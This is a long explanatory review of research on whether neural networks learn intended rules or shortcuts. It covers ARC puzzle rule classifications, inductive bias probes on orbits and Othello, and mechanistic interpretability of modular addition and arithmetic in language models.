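Beger and colleagues sorted the stated rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule matched the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule worked on all the demonstrations but used some other pattern, and an incorrect rule failed on the demonstrations. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed the classification, and the team discussed doubtful cases. When four researchers classified 192 rules independently, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

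The table covers only correct answers, from models that had text input and could run code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Cells, rows and values also came up more often in the models' rules than in people's, while shapes and objects came up less often.

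### A rule that treats colours as numbers

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test, but it depends on which digits encode the colours, and that choice is arbitrary.

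Some invented rows show when the rule works. The standard encoding represents blue as 1, red as 2, green as 3, yellow as 4, orange as 7 and brown as 9.

| Row | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | Red | Red |
| Yellow, yellow, orange, yellow, yellow | 4 4 7 4 4 | Orange | Orange |
| Blue, brown, green | 1 9 3 | Brown | Green |

In the first row, every colour appears once, so the rule returns the second smallest digit, which happens to be in the middle. In the second row, orange is the only colour that appears just once. The third row is the same as the first, except that brown replaces red. The middle digit is now the largest, so the rule picks green and gets the answer wrong.

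Beger and colleagues found many rules of this kind. In a puzzle about which colour lies above another, o3 received the colours as digits and looked for the "largest" colour, because the out-of-place colour had the higher digit in both demonstrations. The researchers do not call such rules wrong, since they fit everything in the demonstrations. A solver given a table of digits has some reason to think that their order matters, but a model that uses this order has not inferred the spatial idea the puzzle is meant to test.

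Other unintended rules did not involve the digits. One puzzle showed overlapping shapes, and the solver had to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This makes some sense, because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. The rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too, so those grids would not have exposed it. It would fail if a sparse shape lay on top of a solid one.

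### When accuracy is too low

When the tasks were presented as images, o3 answered only 29.2% correctly, even when it could run code, but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Accuracy alone therefore understates how often it found the intended rule. In about half of o3's image tasks, Beger and colleagues identified visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid or putting an object slightly out of place.

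The published percentages also show how often a model had both a right answer and the intended rule. All the models in this table could run code.

| Model and input | Right answer | Intended rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 44.2% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
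| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 4.0% |

With text, o3 was about 21 points more accurate than Claude, yet the two stated the intended rule equally often. Claude made more mistakes when applying that rule, and o3 more often reached the right answer by another rule. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times without code, o3 was again more accurate, by 13 points, but the two were within a point of each other in how often they stated the intended rule.

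Accuracy can also both understate and overstate how often a model finds the intended rule. With images, o3 found the intended rule but gave the wrong answer on about 20% of tasks, and gave the right answer without finding the intended rule on about 9%.

### Whether a model uses the rule it states

A model might find an answer one way and then state a rule it did not use, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each answer grid followed the stated rule. The grids followed the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined for every model, and in 98.1% for o3 with text.

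A match between a model's stated rule and its output grid is limited evidence that the model used that rule, because on many test grids the intended and unintended rules give the same answer. The match is stronger evidence when the stated rule leads to an unusual mistake. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's stated rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, starting with the lower colour number if there was a tie. Its grid followed the stated rule and was wrong, which suggests that Gemini had used that rule.

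The accuracies offer some further evidence that the rules o3 stated were connected with how it found its answers. On text tasks, its answer was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. We would expect a smaller gap if there were no connection. Difficult puzzles could explain part of the gap, though, because they might both lower accuracy and lead to stranger rules.

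A model's stated rule is evidence about one answer rather than a fixed strategy. In the repeated runs, the overall share of each type of rule stayed about the same, but a model's rules fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tasks.

### How fair the comparison with people is

For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Among the rest, 8.9% came with an unintended or incorrect rule. If all the missing or unclear rules had been unintended or incorrect, the figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many of these people probably just described their rule badly or not at all. The difference between people and o3 is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The earlier experiment also kept people's rules only for correct answers, so we do not know how often people had the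 right idea but drew the wrong grid.

People also saw colours, while the models in the main comparison received digits. People given the puzzles as tables of digits might notice numerical patterns too, and Beger and colleagues say that nobody has tested this. They say their argument does not depend on it, because other researchers had treated high scores on the digit version as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and the rules the models stated show that high scores are not enough to support that conclusion.

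The digits are probably not the only cause of unintended rules. With images, o3 gave an unintended rule for 19.3% of its correct answers, nearly the same share as with text. But this is not conclusive, because o3 could use code to turn the images into numbers and had to answer in digits.

### Changing the problem but keeping the rule

Researchers can also look for unintended rules without asking the model to explain itself, by testing whether its answers are robust to changes that leave the intended rule intact. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, this way on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (the current name for the original ARC) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as 0 with an exclamation mark and 1 with a question mark, and ran each version twice.

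| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

When symbols replaced the usual digits, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 6 to 10 points on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had trained on ARC puzzles and become too dependent on the digits. It may also have been using numerical shortcuts, which don't work with symbols because one symbol isn't larger or smaller than another.

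However, a grid of punctuation marks may simply be harder for a model to keep track of. Swapping the digits among themselves would be a better test, because the model would still be reading digits. If the swap changes their order, a rule based on that order should stop working, as in the row of blue, brown and green. GPT-5.2 also kept over four fifths of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so most of its success did not depend on digits.

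In A2RBench, the rule stays the same and the inputs change. A language model writes each rule as a computer program, and the benchmark then produces new inputs for it. One rule moves the items in a list. If the list has $n$ items, numbered from 0, the program finds the smallest whole number $k$ from 2 upwards that has no common factor with $n$, and moves the item at position $i$ to

$$i \times k \bmod n$$

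With 14 items, $k$ is 3, because 2 divides 14. The item at position 1 moves to position 3, and the item at position 2 moves to position 6. If all the examples had 14 items, a solver might conclude that the rule is always to multiply the position by 3. That rule would fail on a list of 9 items, where $k$ is 2.

On a representative subset of these tasks, the best of the 14 models that Ma and colleagues tested scored 39.8%, compared with 68.5% for people. To check each rule, they wrote a second program that has to recover every input from its output. This check shows that the first program never gives the same output for two different inputs. It doesn't show that a few examples are enough to identify that program, although Ma and colleagues present it as proof that each task has a unique solution. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable inferences from ambiguous examples, but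 people's higher score suggests that ambiguity is not the main problem.

Similar changes lower models' accuracy on school mathematics. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that change the names or numbers in a word problem, or add a condition that is related to the topic but does not affect the answer. Models often solve the original problem but fail on the changed one, and accuracy drops most when an irrelevant condition is added. Some of the changes also make the arithmetic harder, as when 16 becomes 1600, so a drop in accuracy does not always mean that the model had not learned the method.

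Gao and colleagues trained models with up to about 8 billion parameters to solve each problem with symbols in place of its numbers. An equation solver then put the numbers back and calculated the answer. On average, this almost eliminated the drop in accuracy from changed numbers and greatly reduced the drop from useless conditions. Leaving the arithmetic to the solver may explain some of the improvement, but it would not explain the smaller drop from useless conditions. Larger models were already less sensitive to such changes.

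### Current models on the ARC benchmarks

Models have improved greatly on these benchmarks since Beger and colleagues' main experiment. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle had been solved by at least two members of the public. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In December 2026, Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry had scored 91.25% on unpublished puzzles and that four teams had passed 85%.

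Some of the new systems write their rules as programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step reviews the results and can change the answer. If a program produced the final answer, researchers know which rule the system used and can run the program on recoloured grids. But a program can carry out an unintended rule as easily as an intended one, since a rule such as "return the second smallest value" takes only a line or two of code.

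ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve all the games and the best AI systems scored below 1%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, read 160 records of the two models' actions and stated reasoning. One common problem was that a model understood the local effect of a move but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

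By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve almost every game, but its score depended heavily on the setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, at one effort setting it scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score understated what the model could do, much as o3's accuracy with images did. Faisal reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% under the first condition and 100% under the second.

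A game is a more demanding test of a rule than a single grid because a player acts on its idea of the rules many times, and a wrong idea will usually lead to a failed prediction. In a maze game with moving guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to model the guards and another to compare its predictions with what happened. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be difficult without a good model of the games. But the score does not show whether Astra had learned the designers' rules or others that worked on the same levels. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed mechanics and goals, unlike most situations in the real world.

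### The objection from mathematics

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. One objection is that a system that can help do this must have abstractions, so worrying about colour codes in puzzles is beside the point. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers see the same abilities, including planning and memory, behind the proof and behind success on ARC-AGI-3.

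The proof is strong evidence that current models can work with abstractions. It is much better evidence than a score on a held-out benchmark, where the answers might share surface statistics with the training examples. Someone could easily guess correctly whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but a proof has to justify every step and cover infinitely many cases. A computer checked this proof in full. Alpöge guided the work, so Claude does not deserve all the credit, but it is hard to see how a system limited to surface statistics could have contributed much.

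But a model that has an abstraction may still use a shortcut instead of the intended rule on a particular benchmark, if the shortcut is enough. In Beger and colleagues' repeated runs, the same model often gave different kinds of rule for the same task. The models they tested were also much older than the one that worked on the proof, so its success is weak evidence of how they found their answers.

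A model's success in mathematics can be a good reason to question a low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes researchers' puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem. Its score tripled when they let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. It then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The mathematical result was a better guide to the model's ability than its original score, but it could not show which rules the model was following in the games.

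## Whether what was learned carries over to a new task

Learning the structure behind its data should help a network with other tasks that depend on that structure. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and he could predict planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity give the same orbits and also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. "If you only care about orbits, Newton didn't add much," as Vafa (2025) puts it. Researchers therefore have to test a network on something other than orbits to find out whether it has learned something like Newton's laws.

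Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a test of this kind called the inductive bias probe. They first train a network to continue sequences, then fine-tune it (train it further) on a few examples of a new task. With so few examples, the network's answers to other inputs depend heavily on its inductive bias. If it has learned the state that governs its data, it should extrapolate based on that state.

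### How the probe works

The simplest case in the study is an object moving along a line. Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* The frog starts on the first pad and calls out each move as "right", "left" or "stay". A network sees only the calls and learns to predict the next one. The state is the pad the frog is on, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay" lead to the same state, the second pad.

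The probe then has four steps:

1. Label each pad 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Record the labels that this copy gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and let $m_D(x)$ be the answer of the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. Vafa and colleagues calculate two scores from pairs of sequences:

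$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\,m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\,]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr[\,m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\,]$$

R-IB measures whether the network treats sequences that end in the same state, meaning on the same pad, alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes sequences that end on different pads. Both are necessary because a network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB but badly on D-IB. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

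With five pads, every trained network always predicted a legal call. But a transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher with fewer pads.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves from 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white tiles on an 8 by 8 board. The state is the whole board. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning.

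The trained transformer tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that still had the correct legal moves. This makes sense because a network can predict a legal next move without working out every tile.

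However, the trained transformer had learned a good deal about the board. After the researchers fine-tuned it to identify which player had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without earlier training. It also did better on two other questions about the board. The probe did not detect this advantage.

The probe scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the network gets. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB. With 500, it scored 0.58 on R-IB and 0.85 on D-IB.

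Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores do better on new tasks. They divide R-IB by 1 − D-IB and report absolute correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks. The published scores for all ten networks (five designs, each with and without earlier training) give correlations of the same size, but they are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse on the new tasks. An extreme ratio for one network without earlier training explains part of this, but the correlations are also negative among the five networks with earlier training. The Othello results therefore don't support using this ratio to predict how well a network will transfer.

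### From orbits to forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network received their positions at regular intervals, as horizontal and vertical coordinates. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, much as a language model has a token for each word.

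On held-out orbits, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). Compared with a baseline that repeats the planet's last position, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers used these as the state. For the probe, they made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. These outputs are numbers rather than labels, so they measured how similarly the copies treated two inputs by

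$$\hat I(x,x') = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\left(m_D(x)-m_D(x')\right)^2$$

The researchers compared the network's results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the network based its extrapolations on that state, a graph of its values against the oracle's would follow a 45-degree line, but the graph was far from this line. The network often gave similar answers for orbits whose states were very different, and different answers for orbits whose states were similar.

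They also tested the network on gravity directly. The force between a star and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system's planets, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

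| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three omit the distance. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions.

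Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is doubtful because all five samples came from a single fine-tuned network. Its predictions may have followed no short formula, in which case the search would find a different poor fit for each sample.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network cannot infer the force's strength from the positions. The researchers included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the network would have had to memorise them for a thousand systems.

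Two other results avoid this problem. For the planets in our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant. The predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be worked out from their motions. The search then found a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong. These results are good evidence that the networks did not extrapolate according to Newton's law.

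### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had failed. One possible cause is the 7,000 bins. Each bin's token starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the released network, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network needs an accurate map of space to calculate distances, and therefore forces. But this network's forecasts were very accurate, so it may well have represented position in a form that a linear formula could not recover, a possibility they acknowledge.

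They trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet orbiting a star of fixed mass, and made three changes:

- The network received coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with small errors in its own forecasts.
- They varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use.

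The context length determined whether the networks represented forces or ellipses more accurately. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position $\mathbf r_{t+1}$ approximately as

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}$$

where $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. A network with only two positions has little choice but to calculate something like this pull. A network with 100 positions can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it.

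Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover each kind of quantity from the network's internal activity:

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with longer contexts also made more accurate forecasts. A researcher who chose between them by forecast accuracy would therefore choose the one that represented forces less accurately.

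Two positions of context were enough partly because every star had the same mass. In the original data, the star's mass varied tenfold, so two positions would not determine the next one. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks to predict forces, so their results do not show whether the networks that represented forces could use them in a new task.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu says that the original transformer was learning Kepler's laws. That goes beyond the evidence, because the measurements of ellipses came from the new networks. The original transformer may have used ellipses too, or some less general method.

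### A state that a network has but does not use

A network may represent the relevant state and still predict forces poorly after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training with its own bias towards simple features, and it may not lead the network to use what it already represents.

For each of five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of those positions, without saying that these ten values were forces. The models had certainly encountered Newton's law in training, and within each system the right answer was a constant divided by the squared distance. Most of their predictions were still poor, so they evidently failed to recognise that the law applied.

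A system can also represent the current state perfectly but predict wrongly how it will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using a simulated pole attached to a cart. They gave a controller the exact state but added errors to its predictions of the next state. The current state could still be read perfectly, but the controller became worse at swinging the pole upright.

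In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) repeated the force test with several transformer designs, all trained on the same 100,000 simulated orbits. They fine-tuned each on 25 known forces per orbit, using our solar system's eight planets at two sampling rates. They scored the direction of the predicted force from 1 (correct) to −1 (opposite), with 0 for a right angle.

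| Design | Forecast error | Force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions, plus practice at predicting changes in its own representation | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative positions, plus a component that compares pairs of bodies | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The design that forecast orbits best was the worst of the four at predicting the direction of the force. Each design was trained only once, so the differences in force direction may partly reflect chance. The test was also harder than the original one, because the sun is about a hundred times heavier than any star in these networks' training data. But the results suggest that a network's design affects what it can transfer, and that forecasting orbits more accurately does not guarantee more accurate force predictions.

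### Several correct descriptions of the same data

Sometimes the data cannot determine which rule a network should learn. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example with two laws of attraction. Under one, the pull falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. If both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 moves in the same circle under both laws. Even an endless, perfectly accurate recording of this orbit could not show which law produced it. If the object instead starts at rest at distance 2, the pull is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second, so its motion would show which law applies.

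The simulated solar systems contained orbits of many sizes and shapes, which rule out the spring-like law. These orbits fit both Kepler's account and Newton's, because the two predict the same orbits for a single planet around a star. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on one another. A network that had learned to work out the ellipse and move the planet along it would have learned the procedure that generated its data.

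Such a network could still do badly on the probe. The new tasks in the orbit experiment were linear functions of masses, positions and velocities, which are simple in Newton's terms but can be complicated in terms of an ellipse's size, shape and orientation. A poor result shows that the network does not extrapolate in the way the researchers specified, but the network may still have learned a general rule. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify a structure to test for is a limitation for anyone trying to find out which structure a network uses.

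Researchers disagree about how much credit a Keplerian network would deserve. Liu and colleagues describe it as a curve-fitter that is "effectively memorizing the training distribution". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Kepler understood the orbits better when he found that he could derive the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables from a compact geometric model. The second view is more convincing because a few numbers that describe an ellipse predict a planet's position at any time, even for orbits the network has never seen, whereas a curve drawn through recorded positions applies only to those positions.

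Learning Kepler's account would be a failure if the aim was to find a law that also covers forces and falling objects, but not if the aim was to predict the orbits of single planets. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, for which a purely geometric method does not work. Heavy planets that pull strongly on one another would not follow fixed ellipses, so if a network accurately predicted their motion far ahead, that would be evidence that it was not using a purely Keplerian method.

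## What looking inside the network adds

Tests on forces could not show whether the planetary transformer used ellipses or a less general method. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers its components compute between the input and the answer. In some networks they have found a compact procedure that works for every input, and in others a large collection of narrow rules.

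### Reading, removing and swapping

A probe is a small separate model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. Researchers could record a palindrome network's activations on thousands of strings and train a probe to predict whether the middle pair of letters matches. If the probe does well on new strings, the activations contain that information. But a powerful probe might compute the match itself from information about the six letters in the activations. Researchers therefore often limit probes to simple formulas, as Liu and colleagues did with forces and ellipses, or train the same probe on a network with random parameters and compare the results.

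A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. A network that compares only the outer pair may still carry all six letters through to its last layer, where a probe could detect whether the middle pair matches. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change something inside it.

The simplest change is ablation, which means removing a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If accuracy drops, the network was using the component, but we may still not know what for. For example, a network would use a component that tracks letter positions to apply either the palindrome rule or most shortcuts. If accuracy does not drop, another component may have been doing the same job.

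An interchange intervention is more specific. Researchers run the network on one input but replace a component's activation with its activation on a second input, the donor. Suppose they think a component records whether the middle pair matches. They run the network on the palindrome abaaba and copy in the component's activation from abbaba, whose middle letters differ. If they are right, the network should reject abaaba even though it is a palindrome. With abaabb as the donor, where only the outer letters differ, the network should still accept abaaba, because the middle letters match in both strings. The copied activation also occurs on a real input, whereas an activation of zero may never occur.

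### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

The network places each number on several circles, one for each of five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number a lies at an angle of 360° × ka/113. Take 60 + 70, for which the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. At frequency 14, ignoring whole turns, the network does the following:

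1. It places 60 at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of these angles to get the sine and cosine of their total, 38.2°.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between this total and the answer's own angle. The number 17 also lies at 38.2°, so it scores 1, the maximum.

The second step uses a formula from school trigonometry. For the cosine, it gives

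$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B=(-0.914)(-0.468)-(0.405)(-0.884)=0.786$$

At frequency 14, the number 25 lies only 3.2° from 17, so it scores almost as well. One frequency is therefore not enough to single out 17, and the network adds up the scores from all five. The table shows the totals for three possible answers, assuming that every frequency has the same weight, which is only roughly true of the real network.

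| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its final scores increased the loss considerably, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer with short formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy stayed the same. A sixth frequency was clearly visible in how the network encoded the numbers, and a probe could have read each number's position on that circle, but later parts of the network hardly used it.

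This is strong evidence that the network learned modular addition. An answer's score depends almost entirely on its distance from the right answer, as in a system with one shared list of scores. The network uses the same procedure for pairs it never saw in training, but the procedure does not extend to other numbers, because the network has encodings only for 0 to 112.

Looking inside the network also revealed the rule before held-out testing did. The network grokked the task, performing poorly on held-out examples until about 9,400 passes through the training data. But when Nanda and colleagues measured how much it relied on the five frequencies, they found that the general procedure had been forming since about pass 1,400.

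*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network given numbers as pictures also adds them using periodic features and the same kind of trigonometry.

Modular multiplication had looked much messier, with every frequency involved. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analysed it with a tool suited to addition. The network treats each number as a power of a fixed number, so it can multiply by adding exponents. In arithmetic that wraps around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Failing to find a compact procedure in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

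### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two very similar one-layer transformers on addition that wraps around at 59. In the first, a standard transformer, how much each number contributed to later processing could depend on the input, while in the second it was fixed. Both solved the task and placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network added angles, as Nanda's network did, while the other used a different procedure.

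They call the first procedure the clock, because people add hours in the same way. The second, the pizza, uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock face, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint is in the direction of 15° from the centre. 6 and 7 are at 180° and 210°, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 195°. Both pairs add up to 1 o'clock. All pairs with that sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

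This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but the method still works poorly for numbers that are nearly opposite. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another.

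If a network averages in this way, it should be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle. The network with fixed contributions showed this pattern. When the researchers restricted it to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network's encodings also contained three extra circles that hardly affected its answers. Its accuracy was 16.7% with only these circles, compared with 99.7% with only the three main ones.

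A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the two procedures are versions of one general method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and several frequencies together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although neither remainder identifies it alone.

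In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found the pattern expected from averaging in both kinds, including the supposed clock. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

Whether two networks use the same procedure thus depends partly on how detailed the description is. Two programs, for example, can follow the same plan but store their data differently. The dispute matters less for whether these networks learned to add, because under each of these accounts they combine periodic features in a way that works for all pairs of numbers, rather than looking up memorised sums.

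### Language models that add with many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something much less tidy in language models. They studied two sizes of Llama 3, along with Pythia and GPT-J, and gave them no extra training in arithmetic. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =" without writing out any steps.

The researchers first used a form of interchange intervention to locate the components that mattered. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activation with its activation on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the second answer. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the components they identified reproduced 96% of the full model's performance when the activations of all other components were fixed at their averages. Probes could read the right answer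 accurately only from the sixteenth layer onwards, which suggested that the later layers produce it. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to do so.

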